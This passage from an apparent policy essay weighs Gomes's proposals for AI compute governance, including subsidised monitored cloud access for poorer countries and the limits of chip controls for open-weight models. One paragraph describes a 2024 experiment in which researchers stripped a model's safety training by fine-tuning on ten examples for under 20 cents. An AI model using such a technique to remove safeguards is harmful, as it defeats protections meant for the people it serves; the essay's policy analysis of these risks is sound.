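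A specific offer need not be very expensive. At $2 an hour each, renting 100 H100 chips for a year costs about $1.75 million, so doing this for 40 countries would cost about $70 million a year, not counting the staff and training needed to use them. Providing access through a monitored cloud could also help with control. Gomes argues that such subsidised services would keep more activity where auditors can see it, whereas restrictions alone would push users towards smugglers and unsupervised providers. The chip cases show that restrictions lead some buyers to smuggle, but not how many would choose a monitored service instead.

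### Models that anyone can download

Duties based on chips do little about open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. People can run smaller versions on ordinary computers and change them with few resources. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A similar attack worked on an open-weight model. A threshold for large data centres would not catch work on that scale.

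Gomes concludes that governments should use controls built into chips to make open-weight models safer, because these models are one of the few ways poorer countries can adapt AI to their own needs. Such chips are probably years away, and they would not affect the many ordinary computers already in use. For now, the proposal gives a small state little that it can enforce.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on chip controls alone, but it doesn't justify asking small states to search for downloaded models. Their police would have to inspect private computers for files that are lawful in most places and easy to replace. They would do better to investigate frauds and cyberattacks that involve a model, and to answer foreign requests for evidence.
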